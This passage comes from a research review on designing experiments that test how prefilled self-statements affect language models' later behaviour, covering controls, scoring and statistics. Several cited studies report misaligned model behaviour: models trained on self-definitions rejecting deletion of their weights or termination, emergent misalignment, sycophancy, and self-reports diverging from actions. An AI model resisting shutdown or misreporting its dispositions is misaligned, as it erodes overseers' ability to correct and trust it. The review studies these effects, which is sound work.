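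In a prefill experiment, a sentence written by the researcher is off-policy text, meaning that the model didn't generate it in that conversation. If authorship effects depend on the model having generated the text, a hand-written self-statement could have almost no such effect even if the model's spontaneous statements have a substantial one. Comparing hand-written sentences with sentences sampled from the model tests for this.

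Off-policy text had some effect in Khullar and colleagues' study. Ratings shifted for computer-use scenarios that none of the tested models had written. They also shifted for essays that the researchers supplied, but the direction depended on the model. When the essay appeared as its own, Claude 3.5 Haiku was 0.74 points more lenient, while Gemma 3 27B was 2.42 points harsher.

Labels alone had little effect on these ratings. Khullar and colleagues varied the baseline prompt to say that the model had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about its source. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point across the three prompts. This seems to conflict with the results from Kumaran and Nikeghbal, but the tasks differ. A label might make a model more willing to adopt an argument without changing how it grades code. The missing control in *Who Flips?*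 could also explain part of the difference.

### Differences between turns that look like authorship

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same mistake, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. The study measured the gap as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

and found an average of 64.5% across 14 open models. In other words, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the error would do so about 28% of the time when the error was in its own turn.

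Tsui describes this as an effect of conversational role rather than authorship, because the two conditions also differ in the position of the turn. The model continues from an error in its own turn but begins a new reply after an error in the user's turn. Adding "Wait" after the model's erroneous text reduced the gap between the conditions by 89.3%, which suggests that much of it arises from how models continue text. A two-by-two experiment can avoid the difference in position by putting the self-statement in a completed turn.

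Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, isolated the role more cleanly by placing neutral passages in an assistant, user or system message and keeping the rest of the conversation the same. The tested models hadn't necessarily written the passages. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the assistant version produced internal activity distinct from that of both other versions. Only seven models could also recognise the passage as their own when asked. In the other 12 models, the assistant version differed from the user and system versions no more than those two differed from each other. An authorship effect seems less likely in such models, so a null result from one of them may not apply to other models.

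Li and colleagues ran one test that used something very close to a prefilled self-statement. In a number-guessing game, the writer of a message claimed to be the "setter", the player who chooses the secret number. The model should have acted as the setter when the message was in the assistant's turn, and guessed when it was in the user's turn. Five of the seven model configurations did this reliably enough to pass a standard set in advance. Replacing the part of the internal activity that marks a message as the model's own then shifted the role the model took, always in the predicted direction. Authorship can therefore change behaviour even when nobody asks who wrote the text. Unlike a trait, however, the claim to be the setter directly determines the right move under the rules of the game.

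The chat template for Qwen3.8-27B normally adds an empty reasoning block to the model's earlier replies. In their controls, without that block and with reasoning turned off, the probability that the model identified an assistant message as its own fell from 0.79 to 0.10. An experimenter who pastes in a self-statement without the usual formatting may accidentally remove most of the authorship effect.

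### The objection from obedience

Developers train models to give different weight to different parts of a conversation. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the intended order of priority as system messages, user messages, conversation history and then tool results. Moving "I am a careful assistant" from one turn to another changes who appears to be speaking, but it may also change how closely the model follows the statement. That second change could account for the entire 7-point authorship effect in the invented example.

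The neutral sentence only partly solves this problem, because it removes only those effects of the turn that are the same for both sentences. "I am a text-based assistant" doesn't call for any particular behavior, so a model that follows text more closely in its own turn would respond more strongly to "careful" there but no differently to the neutral sentence. In the two-by-two calculation, that difference would look like an effect of authorship.

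The intended order of priority helps separate self-conditioning from obedience, because the model's earlier turns are part of the conversation history, which ranks below the user. If obedience explained everything, "You are a careful assistant" from the user should have at least as much effect as the self-statement, and the same sentence in the system message should have more. A larger effect in the model's own turn would be hard to explain by trained obedience. The quotation is a weaker test, since a report of what another assistant said contains little to obey.

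However, models often depart from the intended order. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions and varied the position, chat role and written label of each while keeping its text the same. All three affected which instruction the models followed. When two conflicting lines shared a message, models followed the earlier one in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either, compared with 23% to 63% when the lines were in separate messages. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed an operator's policy at the start of the conversation less often when it was a real system message than when it was labelled text from the user, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The models' chat formats also put tool definitions in the system message, so the policy's position relative to those definitions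 may explain the difference. In the other kinds of task, the two gpt-oss models followed the policy more often when it was in the system role.

Measuring obedience in the model under test is therefore safer than assuming it. The researcher can put a harmless instruction, such as ending every answer with "tavolin", in each place where the self-statement will go. In the assistant's turn it becomes "I will end every answer with 'tavolin'." If the codeword appears equally often wherever the instruction is placed, but "careful" has more effect in the model's own turn, a general difference in obedience is unlikely to explain why. The check is imperfect, because a model may treat a codeword and a trait differently. Whether a sentence works as an instruction also depends on context. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* gives the example of an email that becomes an implied instruction once the user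 has asked the model to respond to emails.

Another solution is to keep the role fixed, as Khullar and colleagues do in their cross-model comparison, where patches from different models all appear in the assistant's turn. A greater tendency to obey or trust that turn would apply to all the patches, so it can't explain why a model's own patches gain the most. But the text still varies, because different models write different patches.

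For self-statements, a researcher can keep the role and the inserted text the same and change only the user's question. In one version the user asks, "Would you describe yourself as a careful or a daring assistant?" In the other, the user asks, "How would a careful or a daring assistant describe itself? Pick one and write its line." Both questions name the same traits, so that the conversations don't differ in which traits they mention. The assistant's turn contains "I am a careful assistant" in both versions, but it is a self-description after the first question and a character's line after the second. Inserting the neutral sentence after each question instead shows how much the questions themselves change the result.

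## Measuring later behaviour and calculating the effect

In the invented experiment, the researcher measures how often a model asks for a missing detail after a user writes, "Book us a table for Friday." Asking the model whether it is careful would be easier and would probably show a larger effect, but the answer would be weak evidence of how the model acts, because the model could just repeat a sentence already in its input.

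### Outcomes near to and far from the statement

Downstream behaviour is something the model does after the inserted sentence that it could not do just by copying or rewording that sentence. The table lists five outcomes, from nearest to furthest from "I am a careful assistant".

| Outcome | Example | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the statement | Asked what kind of assistant it is, the model answers "careful". | Copying |
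| Answering a questionnaire | The model agrees with "I double-check my work." | Recognising that the item means much the same as the statement |
| Defending the statement | The user writes, "Are you sure?", and the model stands by it. | A general reluctance to back down |
| Reasoning from the statement | Asked whether it would suit work in which mistakes are expensive, the model says yes. | An inference it could make about any careful character |
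| Acting on an unrelated task | The model asks for the time and number of guests before booking. | Treating the statement as an instruction |

The outcomes in the first four rows are all things the model says about itself. A researcher who measured only these could report a strong effect even if the model books tables exactly as it did before. These near outcomes are still useful for checking whether the insertion changed how the model describes itself. If the model doesn't call itself careful afterwards, it is unsurprising that its booking rate stays the same.

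### Self-reports change more easily than actions

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, measured a near and a far outcome of the same intervention. They prompted 12 instruction-tuned models to adopt either an agreeable persona or one with strong self-regulation, and compared them with the same models under default prompts. The near outcome was the models' answers to personality questionnaires. The far outcome was their behaviour on a different task for each trait, chosen because research on people suggests the trait should affect it. For agreeableness, the task measured sycophancy. A model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it switched sides. For self-regulation, the task was the Columbia Card Task, a gambling game in which the player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing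 that some carry a penalty.

The researchers then calculated how well each score predicted whether a model had the persona. Their regression coefficients imply that a rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the agreeable persona by between 37 and 81, depending on the persona's wording. The same rise in sycophantic behaviour multiplied those odds by between 0.95 and 1.4. Self-reported self-regulation also predicted the self-regulation persona well, while risk-taking behaviour did not predict it reliably under any wording. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the questionnaire regressions used six trait scores at once and the behavioural ones used a single score, but the contrast is far too large for this difference in method to explain.

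A more serious objection is that the expected links between traits and behaviour come from humans. An agreeable assistant might disagree politely, so an agreeable persona that leaves sycophancy unchanged would not necessarily be contradicted. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, partly met this objection by testing their scenarios on people first. They kept 11 scenarios in which participants' choices correlated with their questionnaire scores for the relevant trait (correlations of 0.21 to 0.54). For most of the 14 models they tested, assigned personas still appeared more consistently in self-reports than in decisions. They acknowledge that a link found in people may not hold in models.

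Agreement between self-report and behaviour can be misleading. In their results, the small model qwen3-1.7b had a smaller gap between the two than the human participants did, but only because its questionnaire answers and its decisions both stayed near the middle of the scale.

A questionnaire written specifically for language models isn't a good substitute for measuring behaviour either. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote items about habits such as refusing too often or adding unrequested disclaimers. The models' answers had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their open-ended replies. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found that questionnaire and behavioural scores differed by an average of 22.7 percentage points, and that models often described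 themselves as more prone to rash, emotional decisions than their choices showed. Neither study inserted a self-description, so they don't show how much doing so would change behaviour.

### The same internal change in both settings

A questionnaire and a gambling task may put the model in different states, with a persona active in only one of them. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this by making the same change inside the model in both settings. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern, called a direction, to the model's internal activity as it processes text. To find a direction for risk-taking, they typically recorded the activity under two contrasting conditions, such as descriptions of a thrill-seeker and of a cautious person, and took the average difference.

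They steered four open-weight models with directions from several sources. In separate conversations, the models played the Columbia Card Task, played a similar game in which the player pumps up a balloon that may burst, and filled in two questionnaires. An effect counted as clear only if it lay more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random directions. Each count in the table is a number of combinations, for example of one method, one model and one game.

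| Source of the direction | Clear effects on risk-taking | Clear effects on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a person's traits | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions for playing a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

Directions from trait descriptions changed what the models reported about themselves but left their play at chance level. Directions from the models' own choices did roughly the reverse. Only directions from instructions changed both self-reports and play, and their effect on play came largely from cues about quantity, such as an instruction to flip as many cards as possible. After the researchers removed a set of these cues from the instruction directions, 32% of the effect on play remained.

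They also combined a direction that changes behaviour with one that changes self-report, and reversed one of them. In 69% to 89% of these cases, depending on the model, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions, so a model can describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

"I am a careful assistant" resembles the trait descriptions, and a stated intention resembles the instructions. But steering is not equivalent to prefilling, because a prefilled sentence stays in the conversation, where the model can use it in many ways that adding a single direction doesn't reproduce. The zero in the table therefore doesn't predict that a prefilled trait claim will fail to change behaviour.

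The study is also a reason to use more than one unrelated task. A direction taken from choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, although both games are standard measures of risk-taking.

### Defending a claim and reasoning from it

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* measured two outcomes from the middle of the ranking, using a procedure close to a prefilled self-statement, except that the inserted claims were about the world rather than the model. The researchers trained models to speak as historical figures, then collected 120 statements for each figure that are considered false today but the figure would probably have believed. One statement for Charles Darwin was that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

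In the challenge test, the researchers reworded such a statement as something the character says and prefilled it in the assistant's turn. The user then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether the response defended the claim, retracted it, hedged or made no sense. The follow-up reasoning test replaced the challenge with a question whose answer depends on the claim. For a claim about the aether, the question might be whether light could cross completely empty space. The judge decided whether the answer was consistent with the claim.

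The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training.

| Training | Defended the claim | Reasoned consistently from it |
|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning used 300 answers written in character. Open Character Training starts from a written account of the character's voice and worldview, trains the model to prefer replies that fit this account, then trains it on self-descriptions in character. Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour across many areas that can follow training on a narrow set of harmful examples, in this case bad medical advice. The researchers tested the misaligned model on different claims, including denials of historical atrocities, so its row isn't directly comparable with the other two. The smaller Qwen 3 8B defended 17.3%, 41.6%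 and 43% of claims after the same three kinds of training.

The persona-trained Llama model identified itself as the character in 98.4% of its answers to questions about who it was. It still gave up most of the character's false beliefs after one mild challenge, often while continuing to speak as the character. It defended 64.9% of true statements that the character would also have accepted, so it was not giving in to every challenge. It defended only 0.5% of prefilled false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected, so it was not defending prefilled falsehoods indiscriminately. An experiment on self-statements needs the same comparisons, because a high defend rate for "I am a careful assistant" means little if the model defends "I am a daring assistant" just as often.

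In all three rows, models reasoned from a claim more often than they defended it, although reasoning is ranked further from the statement, so a test ranked further away isn't necessarily harder. Part of the difference probably comes from the wording of the tests, because the challenge pushes the model to retract the claim, while the reasoning question doesn't dispute it.

The study's biographical-fact controls use a different measurement, a truth probe, which is a simple classifier that the researchers trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. They measured how the probe's scores changed with 32 facts in the conversation. The "protection gap" is the change in score for falsehoods the character would have believed minus the change for falsehoods the character would have rejected.

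| Facts in the conversation | Gap in Llama 3.3 70B | Gap in Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Matched: the character's own biography | +0.88 | +1.18 |
| Shuffled: facts from other characters' biographies | +0.67 | −0.27 |
| Neutral: encyclopedia text | +0.36 | −0.16 |

In Llama, encyclopedia text alone produced about 40% of the full gap, so comparison texts are still necessary when measuring a model's internal activity instead of its replies. The researchers did not run these controls for the defend rates, so they can't show how much of the 14.2% or 62.3% depends on the particular character.

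### Scoring the replies

The judge should not see the prefill. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added irrelevant cues, such as the supposed source or date of an answer, to comparisons judged by language models. The judges often changed their verdicts without mentioning the cue. A judge that reads "I am a careful assistant" at the top of a conversation could likewise rate the same reply as more careful. In the booking experiment, the judge needs only the user's request and the model's response. This is another advantage of far outcomes, because a judge has to see a claim to decide whether the model defended it.

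Researchers should score only the text that the model generated. If the prefill opens the current turn with "I would rather check than guess" and a program scores replies by searching for the word "check", every reply in that condition will pass, whatever the model writes. The model may also repeat the inserted self-description ("As a careful assistant, I'd like to know the time"), which reveals the condition to the judge. This is less likely to affect the score if the judge answers a narrow question, such as whether the reply asks for the time or the number of guests.

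Human raters should check a sample of the judge's scores. In the study by Contreras, models' self-reports on one group of traits correlated at 0.53 with language-model judges' ratings and at 0.18 with humans' ratings. Judges and tested models may share an idea of what a good assistant is like, and agreement between them could then look like a real effect. Once a judge passes this check, refining it further adds little precision. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how fine-tuning changes models' behaviour and found that the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison. Most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models.

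Each task should appear in every condition, so that a difference between conditions can't come from one of them having easier tasks. The tasks should also vary in wording. Kaplan wrote each question in six ways, which prevents one odd phrasing from determining the result.

An effect is hard to detect on tasks where the model almost always or almost never shows the behaviour. A sentence that doubles the odds of asking for a missing detail raises a rate of 50% to 67%, but a rate of 95% only to 97%. In a two-by-two experiment, this can hide an authorship effect, or make one appear if the two formats start from different rates. A short pilot with the neutral sentence can identify tasks with moderate rates.

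Reasoning can push a model's score towards a limit such as 100%. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was 75% harmful. With reasoning off, the model turned down unneeded power or resources 30 percentage points less often than a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the difference was about 1 point, too small to distinguish from chance. The limit at 100% explains only part of this. A self-statement might also change answers given without reasoning but not those given with it, so both settings are worth testing where the model has them.

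Researchers should decide before the experiment which replies to exclude, because the inserted text can affect which replies are missing. In another test, Kaplan placed 100 exchanges of medical advice in the conversation as if the model had written the answers. With correct advice, the model answered all 790 test questions. With harmful advice, it ran out of tokens while reasoning and left 55 unanswered. Kaplan found no shift in behaviour among the questions it did answer. But if all 55 missing answers would have been bad, the true rate of good answers would be up to 7 points lower than the rate among answered questions. Reporting the missing replies separately, along with this worst case, avoids hiding such a difference.

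The main outcome also needs to be chosen in advance. Kaplan first tried seven kinds of behaviour, picked the two with the clearest changes and wrote new questions for them. For one of the two behaviours, the drop was about 18 points in the first run and 12 with the new questions. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers choose an outcome because its effect looked large.

### Intervals and sample sizes for the invented example

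Suppose the researcher collects 400 independent replies in each of the four cells, using a different task for every reply. The rates are again 58% ("careful") and 42% (neutral) when the description is in the model's own turn, and 50% ("careful") and 41% (neutral) when it is quoted.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out formulas for comparing two models, and they work equally well for comparing two inserted sentences. For rates p1 and p0, each from n replies, the standard error of the difference is

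SE = √( p1(1 − p1)/n + p0(1 − p0)/n )

and the 95% interval is

(p1 − p0) ± 1.96 × SE

For the 16-point effect in the model's own turn, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42/400 + 0.42 × 0.58/400) = 0.035. The 95% confidence interval is 16 ± 6.8 percentage points, or about 9 to 23, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The authorship effect combines all four rates, so its standard error has four terms:

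SE = √( (0.58 × 0.42 + 0.42 × 0.58 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.41 × 0.59)/400 ) = 0.049

The interval is 7 ± 9.7, or about −3 to 17 points. The data clearly show that the sentence has an effect, but they can't show whether it matters that the sentence appears as the model's own words.

To plan an experiment, the researcher chooses the smallest effect worth finding, δ, and how often the experiment should find it. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size δ (80% power), each cell needs

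n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

where V is the sum of p(1 − p) over the cells in the comparison.

| Effect | V | δ | Replies needed per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Careful" against neutral, own turn | 0.487 | 0.16 | About 150 |
| Authorship | 0.979 | 0.07 | About 1,570 |

Detecting the authorship effect takes more than ten times as many replies per cell as detecting a difference between two rates. The authorship effect is calculated from four rates, so its variance is about twice as large. It is also less than half the size of the two-rate difference, which requires about five times the data because the number of replies needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. With only 400 replies per cell, an experiment would detect a true 7-point authorship effect about 29% of the time.

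### Pairing and repeated items

These calculations treat every reply as independent. If the same 400 tasks appear in every cell, the researcher can subtract the results task by task. Some requests make almost any assistant ask for more detail, and those differences between tasks then largely cancel. For two conditions A and B, Miller gives the variance of the paired difference as

( Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B) )/n

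where Cov, the covariance, is positive if the tasks that prompt a question in one condition tend to do so in the other. If results for the same task have a correlation of 0.3 between every two cells, all the intervals shrink by about 16%. The authorship interval becomes ±8.1, and the required number falls from 1,570 replies per cell to about 1,100.

Repeated replies to the same task have the opposite effect on the calculation. They are not independent, so 10 replies to each of 40 tasks contain less information than one reply to each of 400. With K replies per task in each cell and n tasks, the standard error of a paired difference is

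SE = √( (ω² + σ1²/K + σ0²/K)/n )

where ω² is the variance of the true effect between tasks, and σ1² and σ0² measure the randomness of replies to a single task in each condition. More replies per task reduce only the last two terms. Suppose the effect of "careful" varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, so ω² is 0.04, and each σ² is 0.20.

| Tasks | Replies per task | Replies per cell | 95% interval |
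|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | ±6.5 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | ±8.8 points |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | ±6.5 points |

Treating the 4,000 replies in the last row as independent would give an interval of ±2.2 points, about a third of the correct width. Miller found an error of the same size in real data from a reading test with several questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, also warns that repeated samples of one item need this correction.

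The simplest remedy is to average the replies to each task within each cell, calculate one difference per task and estimate the uncertainty from the spread of those differences. Paraphrases of a task are grouped as one task. In Kaplan's data, the similarity between paraphrases of a question up to tripled the variance of a comparison, so the intervals were calculated by resampling whole questions.

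Temperature controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. Setting it to zero removes the randomness between replies but isn't a good way to narrow the interval. Miller warns that it changes the behaviour under study and can make tasks differ more from one another. When a single token such as "yes" or "no" decides the outcome, the researcher can use the probability the model gives to that token, which has no sampling noise.

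Running one condition twice and comparing the runs as if they were different conditions tests the whole procedure with little extra work. Kaplan did this for 40 model set-ups, and the 95% interval for one main outcome wrongly excluded zero in 2 of them, as expected by chance. A much higher number would suggest a mistake in the calculation or a change in the model between runs.

If the interval includes zero, the researcher should also report how large an effect the experiment could have missed. Kaplan uses the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. For the authorship effect with 400 independent replies per cell, the 90% interval runs from about −1 to 15 points, so the experiment can't rule out an authorship effect almost as large as the sentence's entire 16-point effect.

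## What experiments show about the size and persistence of the effect

In the published experiments closest to a prefilled self-description, researchers have put self-descriptions in system prompts, trained models on them, left models' own questionnaire answers in the conversation, and planted records of past behaviour. The effects range from very small to almost total. Much of this variation depends on how directly the text relates to what the researchers measured.

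### Self-descriptions in the prompt and in training

The Quine Test is the closest of these to the full design. The request for a self-description didn't include any of the 110 test questions, so the descriptions couldn't just list the answers. A text about ocean currents would have caused about half of the shift that models showed after reading their own 500-word descriptions. The general self-description therefore accounts for a drop in similarity of roughly 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. An assigned sentence in the assistant's turn could have a larger or smaller effect.

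The models responded to the system prompt. When Babu and colleagues listed one model's answers to all 110 questions there, other models' similarity to it rose from 0.863 to 0.960. Self-descriptions also changed other models' choices, but mostly in ways that did not bring them closer to the model that wrote the description. In 20 pairings of a writer model with a different reader model, ten pairs became clearly less similar after the reader received a 500-word description, and one became clearly more similar. An experimenter who checks only whether "careful" makes a model more careful could miss such changes. Also measuring the total change in behaviour would reveal them.

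Self-descriptions can have much larger effects when a model is trained on them. Hao and Ho trained five open-weight models on each of five accounts of what "I" refers to, using 1,200 questions and answers per account. Each account also covered when that self would end. For example, a model that is its weights ends when no copy of them exists. The researchers then described a maintainer's proposal to permanently end one of the five things "I" could refer to, with no effect on performance or cost, and asked the model whether it approved.

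| What "I" refers to | Proposal | Change in rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Delete every copy of the weights | +45 points |
| The running process | Terminate the process | +52 points |
| The model family | Retire the whole model series | +27 points |
| The goal | Replace the goal | +8 points |
| The preferences | Replace the preferences | +24 points |

The training didn't make the models resist change in general. For proposals about something other than their trained self, the rejection rate fell in 14 of 20 comparisons. The models' decisions were also consistent with the definitions. Those trained to identify with their weights approved a shutdown in 74% of cases if an identical copy would take over, compared with 47% for the untrained models. If an unrelated model would take over, they approved in 18% of cases, compared with 58% for the untrained models.

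Preferences and actions were filtered out of the training examples, so the models weren't repeating a choice they had learned. But the definitions are closely related to the proposals. A model that has learned that it ends when its weights are gone needs only one more step to object to their deletion, while "I am a careful assistant" has no such direct implication for a restaurant booking. The choices were also hypothetical, and training on 1,200 examples is a much stronger intervention than prefilling one sentence. A researcher could insert one of the same definitions into an earlier answer from a model without this training and measure how much of the 45-point effect remains.

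One inserted line can strongly affect a model's later output when that output is close to the line itself. In an experiment from *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers showed a model ten numbered options, told it to choose one secretly and had it reply "DONE". Its later answers about which option it had chosen were spread across all ten, so the instruction had not produced a hidden choice for it to report. When the researchers then had the model pick an option by sampling and placed that choice in the conversation, its later preference matched the choice in about 99% of continuations. The effect is strong, but copying could explain it.

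*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that, in word-association tests, models tended to favour the name of whichever model they identified as at the time. A claim such as "I am Gemini" might therefore change associations that it doesn't mention, but associating a name with pleasant words is still far from carrying out a task differently.

### Self-reports kept in the conversation or removed from it

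Researchers can also learn about the effect of a self-statement by removing it. In the study that distinguished common-cause coupling from context priming, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 11 models a questionnaire and then a behavioural task. In some runs the task followed in the same conversation, and in others it began a new one with the same settings but no record of the questionnaire. The models generated their own answers, so the researchers didn't assign the self-statement as they would in a prefill experiment.

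The main questionnaire came from psychology's Theory of Planned Behavior, in which attitudes, social pressure and a sense of control shape a person's intention to do a specific thing, and that intention predicts whether they do it. The questions therefore name the behaviour. For the card game that measures risk-taking, one question is whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully, whereas a typical question about the Big Five, the most widely used set of broad personality traits, would be whether it is cautious in general.

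Two of the four tasks were the card game and the sycophancy test that the same research group used in *The Personality Illusion*. In the honesty task, the model answered factual questions, rated its confidence and later rated it again. The last task tested for implicit bias by checking whether the model paired groups with stereotypes when it sorted words. For each model and task, the researchers ran about 54 combinations of temperature, random seed, system prompt and questionnaire version, then calculated the correlation between self-report and behaviour.

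| Task | Self-report | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Most of the honesty correlation remains after the separation, so the text of the questionnaire probably explains only a small part of it. The implicit-bias correlation also remains, but it is negative. Models that reported a stronger intention to sort without bias produced more stereotyped pairings.

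For sycophancy, the correlation disappears because the models' behaviour changed between the same-conversation and separate-conversation runs, not their self-descriptions. The correlation between the two runs was 0.59 for sycophancy self-reports and −0.02 for sycophantic behaviour. In Qwen3-235B the behavioural correlation was −0.96, so the settings in which it gave way to the user most often with the questionnaire present were generally those in which it did so least often without it. Something in the text of the questionnaire was affecting what the models did.

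The models differed widely. Averaged over the tasks, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14 in Qwen3-235B and only from 0.75 to 0.65 in Claude Haiku 4.5, while in Llama 3.3 70B it rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B were the only two of the 11 models with a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations.

Models' answers about their broad traits predicted almost nothing about their behavior, even when the answers were still in the conversation. The best correlations for honesty, sycophancy and the card game were 0.06 to 0.07. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were statistically significant, and two of those were in the opposite direction from expected. This gives some reason to doubt that "I am a careful assistant" would have a large effect, since it resembles a broad trait more than an intention. But the models gave these answers under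 ordinary conditions, so the answers may have varied too little to show what an assigned description would do.

The researchers also gave the models 30 different character descriptions, which made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of combinations of model and task. But the correlation between self-reported sycophancy and sycophantic behavior across separate conversations rose only to 0.09. The descriptions affected what the models reported more than they affected the link between those reports and the models' actions.

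### Separating the question from the answer

Starting a new conversation removed both the questions and the answers, so the lost sycophancy correlation can't show which had affected behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues warn that a question can act as a weak instruction, which applies here because one version of the sycophancy questionnaire was about relying on independent judgement and the other was about deferring when uncertain.

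Researchers can settle this by pairing each question with each prefilled answer. The questions are "Do you intend to keep your own view when others disagree?" and "Do you intend to defer to others when you are unsure?" The answers are "I intend to keep my own view" and "I intend to defer when I am unsure", and both make sense after either question. The table uses invented numbers to show how often the model then drops its position on a moral dilemma after a user disagrees.

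| | Inserted answer: keep own view | Inserted answer: defer |
|---|---|---|
| Question about keeping its view | 22% | 30% |
| Question about deferring | 40% | 48% |

The effect of the answer is the average difference between the columns, and the effect of the question is the average difference between the rows:

answer: ( (30 − 22) + (48 − 40) )/2 = 8 percentage points

question: ( (40 − 22) + (48 − 30) )/2 = 18 percentage points

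Suppose the researcher instead lets the model answer for itself, and it endorses whichever policy the question mentions. Then only the 22% and 48% cells occur. The researcher sees a 26-point gap between runs in which the model said it would keep its view and runs in which it said it would defer. The answer accounts for only 8 of those points, and the other 18 would remain even if the answer had no effect.

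The same experiment with "careful" and "daring" would test a trait instead of an intention.

### Essays written by choice or on demand

Models also produce text that implies an attitude without describing themselves. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. They then told the model that the next task was unrelated and that it should not base its answers on the essay, and asked for four ratings of Putin. The ratings were about one standard deviation higher than the control after a favourable essay and about one standard deviation lower after an unfavourable one.

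This copies induced compliance experiments on people, in which participants argue for a position they don't hold. In the human studies that Lehr and colleagues build on, participants' attitudes moved towards the position they had argued for mainly when they believed they had chosen to write the essay. Dissonance theory attributes the change to discomfort at acting against one's views, while self-perception theory attributes it to people inferring their attitudes partly from what they have done.

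The researchers therefore ran a larger experiment with 900 conversations. In half of them, they told GPT-4o which kind of essay to write. In the other half, they said it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful. The table gives the change in the ratings, in standard deviations, relative to the control essay written under the same condition.

| Essay | Ordered | Offered a choice |
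|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

About three-quarters of the shift occurred even when the model was given no choice. An earlier essay full of praise makes further praise a more likely continuation, and Lehr and colleagues accept that this "context window effect" may explain much of the result. They argue that it can't explain the remaining quarter, since whether the model had a choice should make no difference. They interpret the difference as a functional analogue of a human self. Adjusting for the essays' quality and positivity, as rated by another model, barely changed the effect of choice, so better essays don't seem to be the reason for it.

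The effect may have a simpler explanation. An essay is stronger evidence of its writer's opinion if the writer chose to write it than if it was assigned. A model that predicts what a character will say next could use this difference for any character, including one it isn't playing. The words "freely choose" also stay in the conversation and might affect the ratings directly. To test these explanations, a researcher could insert the same essay after both prompts and compare the model's own ratings with its predictions of another writer's ratings. If choice increased both by the same amount, explaining the effect wouldn't require the model to have anything like a self.

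It can also matter who a text is credited to. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested eight models on moral dilemmas and found that none was more committed to a position credited to the user than to one credited to itself. The main limitation of the Putin experiment as evidence about prefilled self-descriptions is that the ratings concern the same man as the essay. Nobody measured whether praising Putin changed how GPT-4o performed an unrelated task.

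### Inserted conduct

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) wrote actual mistakes into models' turns, rather than a self-description such as "I often make mistakes". They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn the user named a word, and the model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. Almost all the models could do a single step nearly perfectly.

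Accuracy fell over long conversations, perhaps because the models were repeating their own mistakes or because the input was getting longer. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they chose, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a planted error didn't automatically make the next answer wrong.

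In the smaller models, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history was entirely correct, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Very large models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect after a correct history but also got worse as the errors increased. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of errors self-conditioning. Because the researchers chose the errors, they could show that text in the model's own turn caused the decline, but they did not test whether the same errors would do as much harm if another assistant had made them.

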